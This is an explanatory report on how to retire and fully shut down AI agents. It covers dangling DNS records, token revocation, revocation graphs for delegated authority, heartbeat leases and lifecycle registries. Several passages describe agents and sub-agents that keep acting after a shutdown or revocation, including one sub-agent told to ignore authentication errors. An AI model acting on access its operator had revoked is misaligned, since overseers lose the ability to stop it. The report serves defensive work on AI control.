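Researchers have tested simpler warnings against control groups. They found many vulnerable sites or servers, warned the owners of a random selection, and compared how many in each group fixed the problem. None of these experiments concerned dangling records, but they show how owners respond when a stranger warns them about a fault.

In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Ben Stock and colleagues monitored 44,790 websites for a month. Most ran outdated versions of WordPress, a program for building websites. The other 925 had flaws in their own pages that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. The researchers randomly divided the sites into five groups and sent an email and up to two reminders about the sites in four of the groups. They wrote to standard addresses at the site, the contact in the domain's public registration record, the hosting provider,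 or a security response team that could pass the warning on.

| Who received the warning | WordPress sites fixed | Other sites fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 23.3% | 2.2% |
| Standard addresses at the site | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Registered domain contact | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| Hosting provider | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Security response team | 25.9% | 16.8% |

For WordPress, the warnings raised the share of fixed sites by only two or three percentage points, because many owners were installing the new version anyway. The best channel increased the number of fixed sites by 13.8% relative to the control group, according to corrected figures in an *Errata Slip* by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues. For the other flaws, no update was available, and the warnings raised the share of fixed sites from about 2% in the control group to almost 13%.

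A dangling record is more like the second kind of flaw, since no software update will remove it. Warnings may therefore lead to proportionally many more fixes, even though most recipients still do nothing. The comparison is loose, because the 925 sites were among the 10,000 most popular on the web and probably had more staff to deal with a warning than most owners of a forgotten subdomain.

The main obstacle was reaching anyone. The researchers could confirm receipt of only 5.8% of their 35,832 reports. Owners who read a report fixed the problem about 40% of the time. In a separate experiment, Li, Durumeric and colleagues also had trouble finding the right contacts when they notified thousands of network operators (*You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016). *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding and notifying large numbers of contacts as harder than reporting a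 flaw to a software maker.

The experiment closest to the problem of dangling records tested warnings about name servers dangerously set to let anyone on the internet change their records. In *Make Notifications Great Again*, Cetin, Gañán and colleagues (2017) found 3,967 contacts for such servers and ran three email campaigns, first to the servers' operators, then to the owners of the affected domains, and finally to the companies whose networks the servers were on. Each campaign had a control group, a group that received an ordinary email, and a group whose email also linked to a website where recipients could watch a harmless demonstration on their own domain.

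The warnings significantly increased the share of people who fixed the setting, among those they reached. The demonstration made no measurable difference, and few people tried it. Writing to the operators worked slightly better than writing to the domain owners, even though the owners had more to lose and, as paying customers, could have put pressure on the operators. Before the third campaign, the researchers checked the servers whose owners had heard nothing in the first two, and 95% were still vulnerable, so wrong DNS settings are evidently rarely corrected within a few weeks without a warning.

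Because emailed warnings had disappointing results, *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested cutting vulnerable machines off from the network until their owners fixed them. A company can do the same to an agent on its own systems that nobody is responsible for, though an outsider can't do it to someone else's server.

Much less is known about what happened after warnings about dangling records themselves. Frieß and colleagues notified more than 300 organisations whose names attackers had taken over, but they don't report how many then removed the records, or how quickly compared with organisations they hadn't contacted. Bromiley (2023, *London Councils & pirate books*) found that someone had taken over a London Councils subdomain and was using it to send visitors to a site with pirated books. The organisation had published a security contact in a standard file on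 its website, so it was easy to warn, and its staff fixed the problem within minutes. A single case can't show how much such a file helps, but the file removes the step at which most of the experiments' warnings failed.

### Certificates and blocklists

An owner who has missed a dangling record may still be able to limit the damage or notice the takeover early. CAA records, which restrict who may issue a domain's certificates, are often recommended, but a hijacker can get around most of them by becoming a customer of a permitted issuer. *Securing Cloud Services against Squatting Attacks* advises owners to choose an issuer that doesn't give certificates to whoever controls the web server.

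Few owners use these restrictions. In Frieß and colleagues' data, only 2% of parent domains had a CAA record, and 0.4% limited certificates to companies that charge for them. About half of the restricted domains still had hijacked subdomains with valid certificates, but the paper doesn't give the share for unrestricted domains, so we can't tell how much difference the records made. Some issuers can restrict certificates to one customer's account, which would stop a hijacker from getting one through a different account, but the paper has no data on how well this works. Even if a restriction worked perfectly, the hijacker would still control the subdomain and would only be denied a certificate.

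Public certificate logs help attackers find names, but they are more useful to owners, who can sign up for an alert whenever a new certificate appears for any of their subdomains. Frieß and colleagues write that the alert typically arrives within a few hours and costs little or nothing. Some hijackers would have been easy to notice because they requested certificates for many individual subdomains during two short periods, in summer 2017 and late 2022.

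But owners get an alert only if the hijacker gets a certificate, and just 18.2% of the hijacked names had a valid one. Somebody also has to recognise which certificates the organisation didn't request. At the American deposit insurer, a detection tool emailed staff about new certificates, and they decided whether each was authorised. Making those decisions in a large organisation would be difficult without an inventory. Nobody appears to have measured how much sooner owners with such alerts end a hijack.

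Blocklists missed almost all of the hijacked names and were too slow to help. Frieß and colleagues estimate that widespread listing takes at least two years, by which time many hijacks are long over.

Owners sometimes learn of takeovers in other ways. In *Don't leave DNS records lying around*, a website owner says she found out about one because she had registered her domain with Google's Search Console, a free service that shows site owners how their pages appear in search results. Search Console seems a sensible place to look, since most of the hijackers were after search traffic, but this is again only one account.

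### What owners said had gone wrong

The stale record in that case was left over from a project that never went ahead. Larger organisations gave less personal explanations when Pauley and colleagues contacted the cloud customers whose data they had received during the experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds*. From the replies they identified several root causes, including a lack of organisational controls, careless upkeep of services and "failure to follow best practices". They don't say how often each occurred, and the last describes the result as much as the cause.

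Pauley and McDaniel's advice for companies suggests a more specific reason. A company that runs its own data centre usually has a block of addresses that nobody else uses, so an old reference to one leads nowhere or to another of the company's own machines. If the company moves its systems to a cloud without changing its habits, the same reference may lead to someone else's machine.

A reference can also become stale even if nobody shuts anything down. GitHub warns that a website it hosts can be taken over after the owner moves to a cheaper plan, if the domain still points to GitHub and the owner never verified the domain. The person who changes the plan may not know that the domain exists. A decommissioning checklist wouldn't help, because people don't usually think of a billing change as decommissioning.

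### Deleting the reference with the resource

Automatic clean-up doesn't depend on anyone remembering to do it. Azure's alias records become empty when the owner deletes the resource they point to. They cover public IP addresses as well as three traffic-routing services, so a company can use them for an ordinary virtual machine.

Infrastructure code can cover more types of resource. With a tool such as Terraform, engineers describe servers, apps and DNS records in text files, and the tool creates them. If the same files define an app and the DNS record that points to it, removing the project deletes both. A record added by hand stays, because it was never in the files.

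AWS and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommend waiting for resolvers' copies of a deleted DNS record to expire before deleting the resource it pointed to. A tool that removes the record and the resource within the same minute skips that wait.

No published study appears to have measured whether alias records or infrastructure code reduce the number of dangling records. When either method covers a record, the benefit follows from how the method works, as it does when a provider never releases a name. The missing figure is the share of an organisation's references that these methods cover.

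Amazon said in 2021 that it would build some of this into its cloud. According to *Securing Cloud Services against Squatting Attacks*, it planned to warn customers who connected certain services directly to a numeric address, search all accounts for stale settings and notify their owners, and offer rules that could block or correct those settings. Amazon does not appear to have published results. Customers still have to switch the rules on, and AWS's *Threat tactic spotlight* states that securing settings in the cloud is the customer's responsibility. Intruder's takeovers in 2026 used released Amazon addresses, so these measures had not reached everyone by then.

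Tools that delete DNS records leave other kinds of references in place. Some of the most sensitive data that Pauley and colleagues received came from Amazon's message service, which kept sending messages to numeric addresses that its customers had given up. Amazon did not automatically cancel these message subscriptions, and the customers kept paying for them. An unexplained charge on a cloud bill may therefore be one of the few signs a customer sees that such a reference still exists.

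## What has to be revoked before an agent has really stopped?

Removing old names and references keeps strangers out, but it does not stop an agent that still has access. When the engineer in the shop example ended the returns agent's main process, the payment key, the nightly schedule and the email sub-agent's mailbox token all kept working. To stop the agent completely, the shop has to revoke every permission the agent held or passed on, and deal with any work that other services had already accepted from it.

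The speed of revocation matters too, because an agent can do a lot in a short time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that an agent making 100 calls a second could make about 6,000 unauthorised calls if revocation took a minute. The same delay would hardly matter with a human user.

### What continues after the process ends

Many access tokens are self-contained. The token lists what its holder may do and when it expires, and the issuer's signature shows that nobody has altered it. A service that checks only the token will accept it until it expires, even if the company has already disabled the account behind it (API Evangelist, 2026).

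OAuth has had a standard procedure for revoking tokens since Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) published *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*. A program tells the issuing server that it no longer needs a token, and the server invalidates it. Lodderstedt acknowledged in the final draft that the invalidation may reach some servers later than others. Revoking one token may also leave related ones working. A long-running program often has a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. If somebody revokes the refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens based on the same authorisation, but only if it supports revoking access tokens.

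Cancelling a task is often only a request to stop. The Model Context Protocol documentation for Ruby developers describes cancellation as "cooperative", meaning that the software does not force a tool's code to end, so a long-running tool has to keep checking for cancellation. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that the stop functions in agent frameworks do not always halt work in progress.

Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software and gives each a token valid for an hour. The operator stops the assistant when it begins producing faulty code, but the sub-agents keep changing and releasing software until their tokens expire.

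Some jobs start because an agent has stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Engineers legitimately use this arrangement, for example, to start a backup when a service crashes. The operator therefore has to disable the waiting job before stopping the agent. If the service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

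Lu recommends recording all the work an agent starts, delegates or schedules, and keeping that record out of the agent's reach. After the shutdown, an independent check should look for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping all of the agent's work. Lu offers this as design advice, without measurements. The advice was written for safety tests of AI systems, but an agent in ordinary use can leave the same kinds of work behind.

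Token revocation, expiry times and cooperative cancellation are in everyday use. The methods below are meant to cover what these miss, but most exist only as research prototypes.

### Withdrawing access that an agent has passed on

A company usually withdraws an employee's access when the person leaves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists many more reasons to withdraw an agent's access, including a finished task, a removed tool, a new model and tampered memory. In many of these cases, the company needs to withdraw one permission and leave others in place.

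Revoking authority is fairly simple if every agent gets its authority from a single parent. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents an Amazon system for running agents that works this way. A new agent's permissions cannot exceed its parent's. When somebody retires an agent, L3M also retires every agent below it, starting with the deepest, and deletes their permissions but keeps their logs.

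An agent with two sources of authority is harder to handle. Suppose the shop also has an orders agent, which uses the same email agent as the returns agent. The email agent passes foreign-language messages to a translation agent. The returns agent also has a refund agent, which books collections through an agent at a courier company. Each line in this graph stands for authority passed downwards:

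```
                   shop
                 /      \
    returns agent        orders agent
      /        \          /
refund agent    email agent
     |               |
courier's agent  translation agent
```

If the shop withdraws only the returns agent's permission to use the email agent, the email and translation agents should keep their access, because the email agent still has authority from the orders agent. A system that cancels everything below the withdrawn link would shut both down, and customers would stop receiving order confirmations.

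Cancelling can also remove too little access. If the shop withdraws the refund agent's authority but can cancel access only in its own systems, the courier's agent keeps its access even though all its authority came from the refund agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule that gives the right answer in both cases:

1. Start from the original source of authority, here the shop, follow every link and list the agents it leads to.
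2. Remove the withdrawn link and make the list again.
3. Withdraw access from every agent that is on the first list but not on the second.

When link *e* is cut from graph *G*, the agents that lose access are, in their notation, reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}), where reach is the set of agents that authority can still get to and the backslash means "without". The table compares the rule with the two simpler methods.

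| Link the shop cuts | Agents that should lose access | Cancelling everything below the link | Cancelling only in the shop's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns agent to email agent | None | Email, translation | Email, translation |
| Returns agent to refund agent | Refund, courier's | Refund, courier's | Refund |
| Shop to returns agent | Returns, refund, courier's | Returns, refund, courier's, email, translation | Returns, refund, email, translation |

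The last row covers retiring the returns agent. If the shop cancels only what is in its own systems, it makes both mistakes, stopping the email agent and missing the courier's agent.

A shutdown often cuts several links at once, and the system has to calculate their combined effect. Suppose the shop withdraws the authority that the email agent gets from both the returns agent and the orders agent. Cutting either link alone would leave the other, so a system that checks each cut separately against the original graph would let the email agent continue. In random graphs with 80 agents each, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the 39,991 combinations the researchers tried.

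The researchers also tested cutting single links in workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for developing agents. They used 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 of which contained an agent with more than one source of authority. Across 1,960 cuts, cancelling everything below the cut link gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases. Cancelling only within one organisation gave the right answer in 49.0%. It left some access in place in all 880 cases where access should have ended in another organisation. VERA was always right because the researchers used its rule to define the right answer.

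The workflows were controlled examples, so these percentages don't show how often real companies would make such mistakes. The researchers also extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. Of these graphs, 31 contained a step with more than one parent. This suggests shared agents are fairly common, although the graphs show only which step can follow another, not who authorised whom.

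VERA is a working prototype in Python. Each organisation signs the links it creates and a list of the links its agents have accepted, so that another organisation can check the result without asking a central authority. In the LangGraph test, the prototype rejected all 760 attempts to forge a withdrawal or hide a link. However, the rule works only if one valid source of authority is enough. If the email agent needed approval from both agents above it, cutting either link should stop it, which would require a different rule.

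Current credentials may not allow such a precise withdrawal. If the email agent uses one mailbox token for all its work, revoking the token also stops the order confirmations. The shop could avoid this by giving the email agent a separate token for each agent it works for.

### When does no authorised work remain?

Even if the email agent rightly keeps its access, it may still have messages from the returns agent in its queue. According to Zhu and Wang, work under a withdrawn authority has ended only when every service where it could take effect rejects any action that relies on that authority. Everything that was outstanding at the withdrawal, or that a service accepted before it began rejecting such actions, must also have a recorded outcome.

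Their protocol checks this in five steps:

1. The operator records the withdrawal, and from then on nobody can issue new permissions under the old authority.
2. Each service puts up a *fence*, a rule that rejects later actions relying on that authority.
3. Each service lists the tasks, credentials, timers and reservations that remain from the agent. It closes each one or moves it to another valid authority.
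4. The services compare their records of messages between them. Each message must have exactly one outcome: accepted, rejected or expired.
5. A verifier combines the services' signed reports into a verdict.

The fourth step is necessary because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. A task can move to another authority only if that authority covers exactly the same action. If the orders agent's authority doesn't cover sending the returns agent's message, the email agent can't send it under that authority, and the task has to end.

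The verdict is "quiescent" if the condition is met, "not quiescent" if known work remains, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. Waiting longer without the missing evidence does not justify a positive verdict. If the payment company gives the shop no way to list pending refunds, block them or learn their outcome, the shop cannot tell whether another refund is coming, so the verdict remains indeterminate. A positive verdict means only that the withdrawn authority can no longer cause new actions at the services covered. Some processes may still be running, and earlier refunds may not have been reversed.

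Zhu and Wang tested their prototype on 17 cases, using local programs and no outside services. In five of the cases, a worker program had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it:

| What the operator did | Cases | What happened to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | It went through after the worker had acknowledged the cancellation |
| Also withdrew the authority | 1 | It went through |
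| Also put up a fence | 2 | The receiving program rejected it |

All 17 cases ended as the researchers expected. A separately written checker gave the same results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide an error. The comparison in the table shows what the fence adds. But the cases cannot show whether real payment companies, mail services and schedulers could supply the evidence the protocol needs. Many may be unable to put up such a fence for a single customer's agent.

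### Receiving a revocation is not the same as enforcing it

An operator who revokes an agent's access usually gets a confirmation. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, argue that this confirmation may come too early. They studied systems in which calls to tools pass through *gateways*, checkpoints that keep their own copy of who may do what. In such a system, a revocation goes through six stages:

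| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a message about it |
| C2 | The receiving system has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiving system has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent's calls |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period |

The records up to C3 look the same whether or not the gateways ever change their behaviour. The researchers therefore count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it and there is evidence for both C4 and C5.

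For their main experiment, the researchers set up 16 machines in Amazon's cloud, including eight gateways and two receivers that each served four gateways. In the faulty runs, they blocked only the connection between one receiver and its gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but 112 of 225 calls went through, and each created a file or a database entry. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a second set of machines. No calls went through when the connection worked normally or after the researchers restored it.

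The four cut-off gateways handled exactly 112 calls, so that figure follows from the experiment's design and doesn't measure how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment does show that a revocation can look successful to the issuer while half of the gateways fail to enforce it.

The researchers also tested a GPT-4.1 mini agent that chose its own actions. It attempted ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition, and they revoked its access after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation reached only the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls. The gateway allowed all of them, resulting in 145 changes. The agent completed few of the tasks, but it could still change files and records using access that the issuer had revoked.

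Asking the issuer again might not solve the problem. In a related test, the issuer had marked the revocation as delivered and no longer had it queued. The system would have to detect that a gateway's confirmation was missing and resend the revocation.

The researchers built a monitor that waits for evidence of C5 and compared it with simpler rules on eight of their own test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that treated storage by the receiver as proof of complete revocation was wrong in seven cases, and one that relied on confirmations from all the gateways was wrong in five. The monitor made no mistakes. Even after every gateway had confirmed, a forbidden action might already have gone through, or the evidence about actions might be incomplete.

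The identity server in these experiments, Keycloak, is real open-source software, but the researchers wrote the receivers and most of the gateways themselves. Their monitor also covers only the gateways somebody has listed, so it can report a complete revocation while the agent continues to work through an unlisted one.

### Access that ends unless someone renews it

All of these methods depend on a revocation reaching the right place. With a *lease*, access ends unless someone renews it, so the system is safe even if no revocation arrives. Coordination systems such as ZooKeeper already use leases, and treat a machine as failed if it stops renewing its session. Short-lived tokens work similarly. Deochake gives 15 to 60 minutes as the usual lifetime of an OAuth access token.

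Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, has built a prototype with much shorter leases for sub-agents:

1. The parent agent produces a signed message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds and sends it to its sub-agents.
2. A sub-agent attaches a recent heartbeat to each request and adds its own signature.
3. The service receiving the request checks the signatures and rejects the request if the heartbeat is more than about 30 seconds old.

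The service needs only a clock and the parent's public key, stored in advance. If the parent stops, its sub-agents can continue for at most *W* + Δ + ε, where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ is the time between heartbeats and ε is the difference between the parent's clock and the service's. With the settings above and accurate clocks, the limit is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, and Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

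Deochake describes this as a 90-fold improvement on OAuth, but the baseline is a one-hour token that nobody manages to revoke. Against a five-minute credential, the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

In a test with five sub-agents running on GPT-4o mini, Deochake stopped the parent and counted what the sub-agents did next. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats and a 20-second limit, they made 48 more calls in about 12 seconds and then no more. Another sub-agent, instructed to ignore authentication errors, kept trying after its heartbeat expired, but all ten attempts failed. The method works even if a sub-agent doesn't cooperate, though the 48 calls made before the cutoff could include many refunds.

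### When renewal fails, or never stops

A service that stops receiving heartbeats cannot distinguish a deliberate shutdown of the parent from a network failure. With Deochake's recommended settings, all the sub-agents would lose access after 40 seconds without a heartbeat, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. Occasional lost heartbeats matter much less. In a simulation where each heartbeat had a 10% chance of being lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests, because a sub-agent had to miss several heartbeats in a row before losing access. But the simulation treated losses as independent, and a real outage can stop every heartbeat at once.

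The operator can allow a longer interruption, for instance by letting the parent issue heartbeats in advance. Sub-agents could then keep working through a short outage, but also for longer after a real shutdown. A slow clock carries a similar risk. When the service's clock was 30 seconds slow, the measured limit rose from 40 to 70 seconds. If the agent needs its access to send the regular signal, an accidental lapse in that access may also set off a job of the kind Lu describes.

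For an orphaned agent, the greater weakness is that the parent renews the lease automatically. A heartbeat shows only that the parent program is running, whether or not anyone still wants it to. If everyone at the shop forgot the returns agent, it would keep sending heartbeats and its sub-agents would keep their access indefinitely. Even if an engineer stopped it, the nightly schedule could start it again with the same signing key, and any sub-agents still running could use their access again. Ordinary short-lived tokens have the same weakness if a program can keep renewing them with a refresh token.

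Deochake acknowledges that the method only limits what happens after somebody stops the parent, and that it doesn't detect problems. To catch an agent that everyone has forgotten, at least one of the permissions it depends on would have to expire unless a responsible person renewed it. The shop could make the agent's access to the refund tool end every three months unless its owner confirmed it was still needed. A forgotten agent would then lose the ability to issue refunds at the next deadline, but so would a useful one whose owner missed the reminder.

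## How would an agent be retired using the practices that worked?

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows an AI agent's retirement from start to finish, so a shop that wants to retire its returns agent properly has to combine what researchers learned about domains, packages and credentials, and fill the gaps with judgement. Suppose the shop in the example could start again from the point where the outside firm is about to take over returns and the engineer hasn't stopped anything yet.

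### The returns agent, step by step

1. The shop puts one person in charge, say the head of customer service, and names a successor in case she leaves. She needs the authority to stop the agent and to forbid anyone to delete part of it too early.
2. She lists the agent's parts and its callers. The parts include the cloud app, the MCP server, the payment key, the nightly schedule, the email sub-agent and the agent's memory. They also include any test copy, which NCSC's *Decommissioning assets*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises retiring along with the original. For the callers, she looks through the app's logs, old order emails and other programs' settings.
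3. Once the outside firm is handling returns, the shop stops new work. It pauses the schedule, closes the webhooks, disables any job that would start when the agent stops, and finishes or hands over open refunds. It also copies the logs, because on some platforms deleting a session deletes its record.
4. The shop revokes the payment key, the mailbox token and the agent's access to the order database, and disables the agent's own account. Somebody then sends a harmless request with each old credential to check that the service refuses it.
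5. The shop removes the references it controls, such as links on its website, entries in other agents' settings and saved conversations that mention the agent's tools. It points returns.shop.example to a page on its own site that sends customers to the outside firm.
6. The shop keeps every name that a stranger could otherwise register. Nobody else can use returns.shop.example while the shop holds shop.example, but shop-returns comes from the cloud provider's shared pool. The shop therefore leaves an empty app there, without credentials. It also keeps any package, GitHub or registry names, and posts a notice that it has retired the agent.
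7. The shop watches for requests to the new page and the empty app, and contacts the callers it can identify. The app answers programs with an error and does not store their messages, which may contain customers' details.
8. The shop deletes the agent's program and secrets, archives the records it needs, and marks the agent as retired. The names stay, and somebody remains responsible for renewing them.

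This order suits a planned retirement. But if the agent is paying out refunds it shouldn't, the shop should revoke its access first and make the list afterwards, even if that leaves some refunds half finished.

### Why the app's name comes last

If the engineer deletes the cloud app on Monday but doesn't correct the DNS record until Friday, a stranger could take over the returns page during those four days, unless an ownership check prevents it. Even if the shop has already revoked every credential, a customer could still type an order number and bank details into the stranger's page.

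Correcting the DNS record first would not protect a delivery company's script that contains the app's azurewebsites.net address. The shop can't edit that script and may not know it exists. Because of callers like this, the shop has to keep the name even after cleaning up everything it can.

The shop could also make the opposite mistake and remove the references to the agent while it still has access. Once the agent was gone from the website and DNS, nothing there would remind anyone that it existed, and it would keep issuing refunds on its nightly schedule. The shop therefore revokes the agent's access before removing the references.

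*Critical Controls*, from New Zealand's NCSC, tells organisations to turn an asset off and then remove its dependencies, such as DNS records. This order is safe for a cloud app if the engineer only stops it, because a stopped app keeps its name. It is unsafe if the engineer turns the app off by deleting it, or if the asset is a virtual machine that loses its IP address when it stops.

### How much evidence supports each step?

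| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Put a person in charge | UK public bodies fixed faults faster once a central service alerted the right people, but there was no control group |
| List parts and callers | Inference: researchers found many callers that owners had missed, but nobody has tested whether lists prevent this |
| Stop new work | A small prototype test, in which scheduled actions went through after somebody cancelled the task |
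| Revoke access and check | Experiments in which services kept accepting calls after a revocation |
| Remove references before releasing names | Large counts of hijacks through leftover references, but no measurement of how many a clean-up prevents |
| Keep the names | Follows from the rule that a name has one holder at a time |
| Watch for remaining calls | Measurements showing that some programs call for years, but none showing how long to watch |
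| Delete or archive | Mostly inference, though npm projects removed abandoned packages sooner if the maintainers had announced the end |

The case for keeping names is the strongest, because it depends only on the holder's behaviour. The case for listing parts and callers has the weakest evidence relative to its importance. If the shop leaves the mailbox token off the list, nobody will revoke it in step 4.

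### What the inventory has to record

The head of customer service could make her list much faster if the shop had kept an inventory while the agent was running. For retirement, the entry would need at least the following:

| Item | Entry for the returns agent |
|---|---|
| Owner and successor | The head of customer service and her deputy |
| Purpose | Handling returns until the shop outsources them |
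| Credentials | Who issued the payment key, mailbox token and database login, and how to revoke each (never the secrets themselves) |
| Tools and sub-agents | Order lookup, refunds, the email agent |
| Callers | Customers with order emails, the nightly job, the delivery company's script |
| Names | returns.shop.example, shop-returns and any registry listing, with renewal dates |
| Review date | The day on which access to the refund tool ends unless the owner confirms that the shop still needs it |

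The list of callers is the hardest item to fill in, because a program can start calling the agent without the shop knowing. The shop would have to update the list from its logs, and would still miss a program that calls once a year.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also proposes recording the agent's memory stores, its data sources, whether it may create sub-agents, and which actions need a person's approval. It recommends a new approval whenever the agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes, but warns that a burdensome process drives people to build agents without registering them. A short form that employees complete is probably more useful than a thorough one they avoid, though the paper doesn't test either.

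### Lifecycle states in proposed and existing systems

*Authorization Architectures* gives each agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. The returns agent would be registered before it received its first credential and active while it handled returns. It would be suspended from step 4, when it loses its access, and retired at the end of step 8. A separate suspended state lets the shop restore the agent without rebuilding it if the shop discovers in step 7 that somebody still needs it.

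In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) tested a registry in which evaluation results determine which of five states an agent may enter: draft, approved, published, deprecated or retired. A deprecated agent still works, but the registry warns its users. The four-state design has no equivalent, although a shop would want one for the weeks in which it asks callers to move elsewhere. Kang and Wang's design, however, has no state for an agent that is temporarily without access.

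They registered six agents that answered questions about personnel and compliance, using three language models, and asked each agent five questions. Four advanced to published status. If a published agent went more than seven days without an evaluation, the registry would flag it and start a new evaluation. An agent that failed would become deprecated, and one that passed would stay published with a new date.

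The test gives little evidence about retirement. No agent went seven days without an evaluation, so Kang and Wang changed the dates by hand to check that the flag worked. They simulated a demotion but did not retire any agent. The scoring also seems looser than the rules, because one agent passed with a correctness score of 0.80 when the stated minimum was 0.90.

A more basic problem is that the weekly check measures how well an agent answers, not whether anyone still wants it. A forgotten agent that handles returns could pass every week for years, and each pass would reset the clock without involving a person. Kang and Wang's sample record lists the agent's model, tools, scores and versions, but no owner, credentials or callers. Their conditions for retirement are more useful: the grace period is over, the agent's users have moved elsewhere, and no traffic remains.

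Kang and Wang built their prototype on Amazon's agent registry, which became generally available in August with approval workflows and audit trails (AWS, 2026). Approval by a person is optional because, according to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, each registry's settings determine whether somebody must review a record before others can find it. The statuses in AWS's *GetRegistryRecord* include draft, approved and deprecated, but not published or retired. A company would therefore have to mark an agent as retired somewhere else. Changing a record's status would not in itself revoke a payment key.

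Microsoft's directory, Entra Agent ID, is closer to what the shop needs because it manages the agent's identity and access as well as its listing. Microsoft defines a *sponsor* as a person accountable for decisions about an agent's lifecycle and access. An agent can also have an optional owner, who manages its technical settings. If a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, a template from Microsoft can transfer the sponsorship automatically "to prevent orphaned agents". But the new sponsor may know nothing about the agent, which would then still be orphaned.

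Microsoft is also previewing a policy for inactive agents, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the company's documentation. If administrators switch it on, the policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. The identity is disabled for a year before it is deleted, which is long enough for someone to notice that an annual task has failed and that the agent was needed.

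That policy would not catch the returns agent, which never counts as inactive because its schedule starts it every night. Another preview feature might catch it, because administrators can require periodic reconfirmation of each agent, like a lease that a person has to renew. Microsoft does not appear to have published figures on how many unwanted agents either feature has removed.

Even in such a directory, an administrator can disable only part of an agent. An agent may have both an identity, which it uses to get tokens, and a user account with a mailbox and a presence in the company's chat. Rencore, which sells software for checking such settings, calls an agent "half-decommissioned" if the administrator has disabled the user account but not the identity. Colleagues no longer see the agent, but it can still get tokens and act.

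### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Four items in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) bear on retirement:

- Govern 1.6 asks organisations to have a way of keeping an inventory of their AI systems, with resources that match their priorities.
- Govern 1.7 asks for procedures to phase out AI systems safely, without increasing risks or making the organisation less trustworthy.
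- Manage 2.4 asks them to assign responsibility for deactivating a system whose results don't fit its intended use.
- Manage 4.1 includes decommissioning in the plans for monitoring a system after its launch.

These items describe results and leave the method to the organisation. The shop could arguably satisfy Govern 1.6 with a list of its agents' names, which would hardly help it find the payment key. NIST is revising the framework. Under a more detailed item for generative AI, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GV-1.7-002*, organisations should consider how long they must keep data, whether data could leak after decommissioning, which other systems depend on the one they are retiring, and whether users have become emotionally attached to it.

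The UK NCSC's more practical guidance tells organisations to think about decommissioning before they buy an asset, check that their records are accurate, and test a plan for reversing the change. The replacement should be working before anyone does something irreversible. Afterwards, the organisation should update its inventory and watch for unexpected effects. These steps fit the returns agent, but the guidance covers hardware, software and data in general and doesn't mention DNS names or credentials. The UK's Government Digital Service is more explicit about takeovers. One reason it gives for retiring old components securely is to remove infrastructure that attackers could hijack.

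NIST has not finished any guidance specific to agents. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, what information an agent's identity should include and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys. They propose a practice guide and are considering standards for it including SCIM, which companies already use to create and remove employees' accounts across many services. South describes a draft extension of SCIM that would give agents their own kind of entry, so that one deletion could remove an agent from every connected service.

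NIST is also planning sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed use cases. (The title follows a September executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents.)

### Consequences that a held name cannot prevent

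Keeping the name shop-returns costs the shop little and stops strangers from using it. But the returns agent also made decisions about customers, and staff came to rely on it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that the effects of an AI system can outlast its removal, and divides what remains into six kinds. The examples from the shop are invented:

| Kind of debris | What remains | Example in the shop |
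|---|---|---|
| Data | The system's classifications in current records | Some customers' files still carry the label "frequent returner" |
| Procedural | Routines that assume the system's output | Staff wait for a risk score that no longer arrives |
| Capability | Lost skills | No employee remembers how to assess a damaged item |
| Equity | Unrepaired harm to particular people | A customer whom the agent wrongly refused is still out of pocket |
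| Accountability | Nobody responsible for repairs | Complaints go to an engineer who has left |
| Legitimacy | Lasting distrust | Customers also distrust the outside firm's system |

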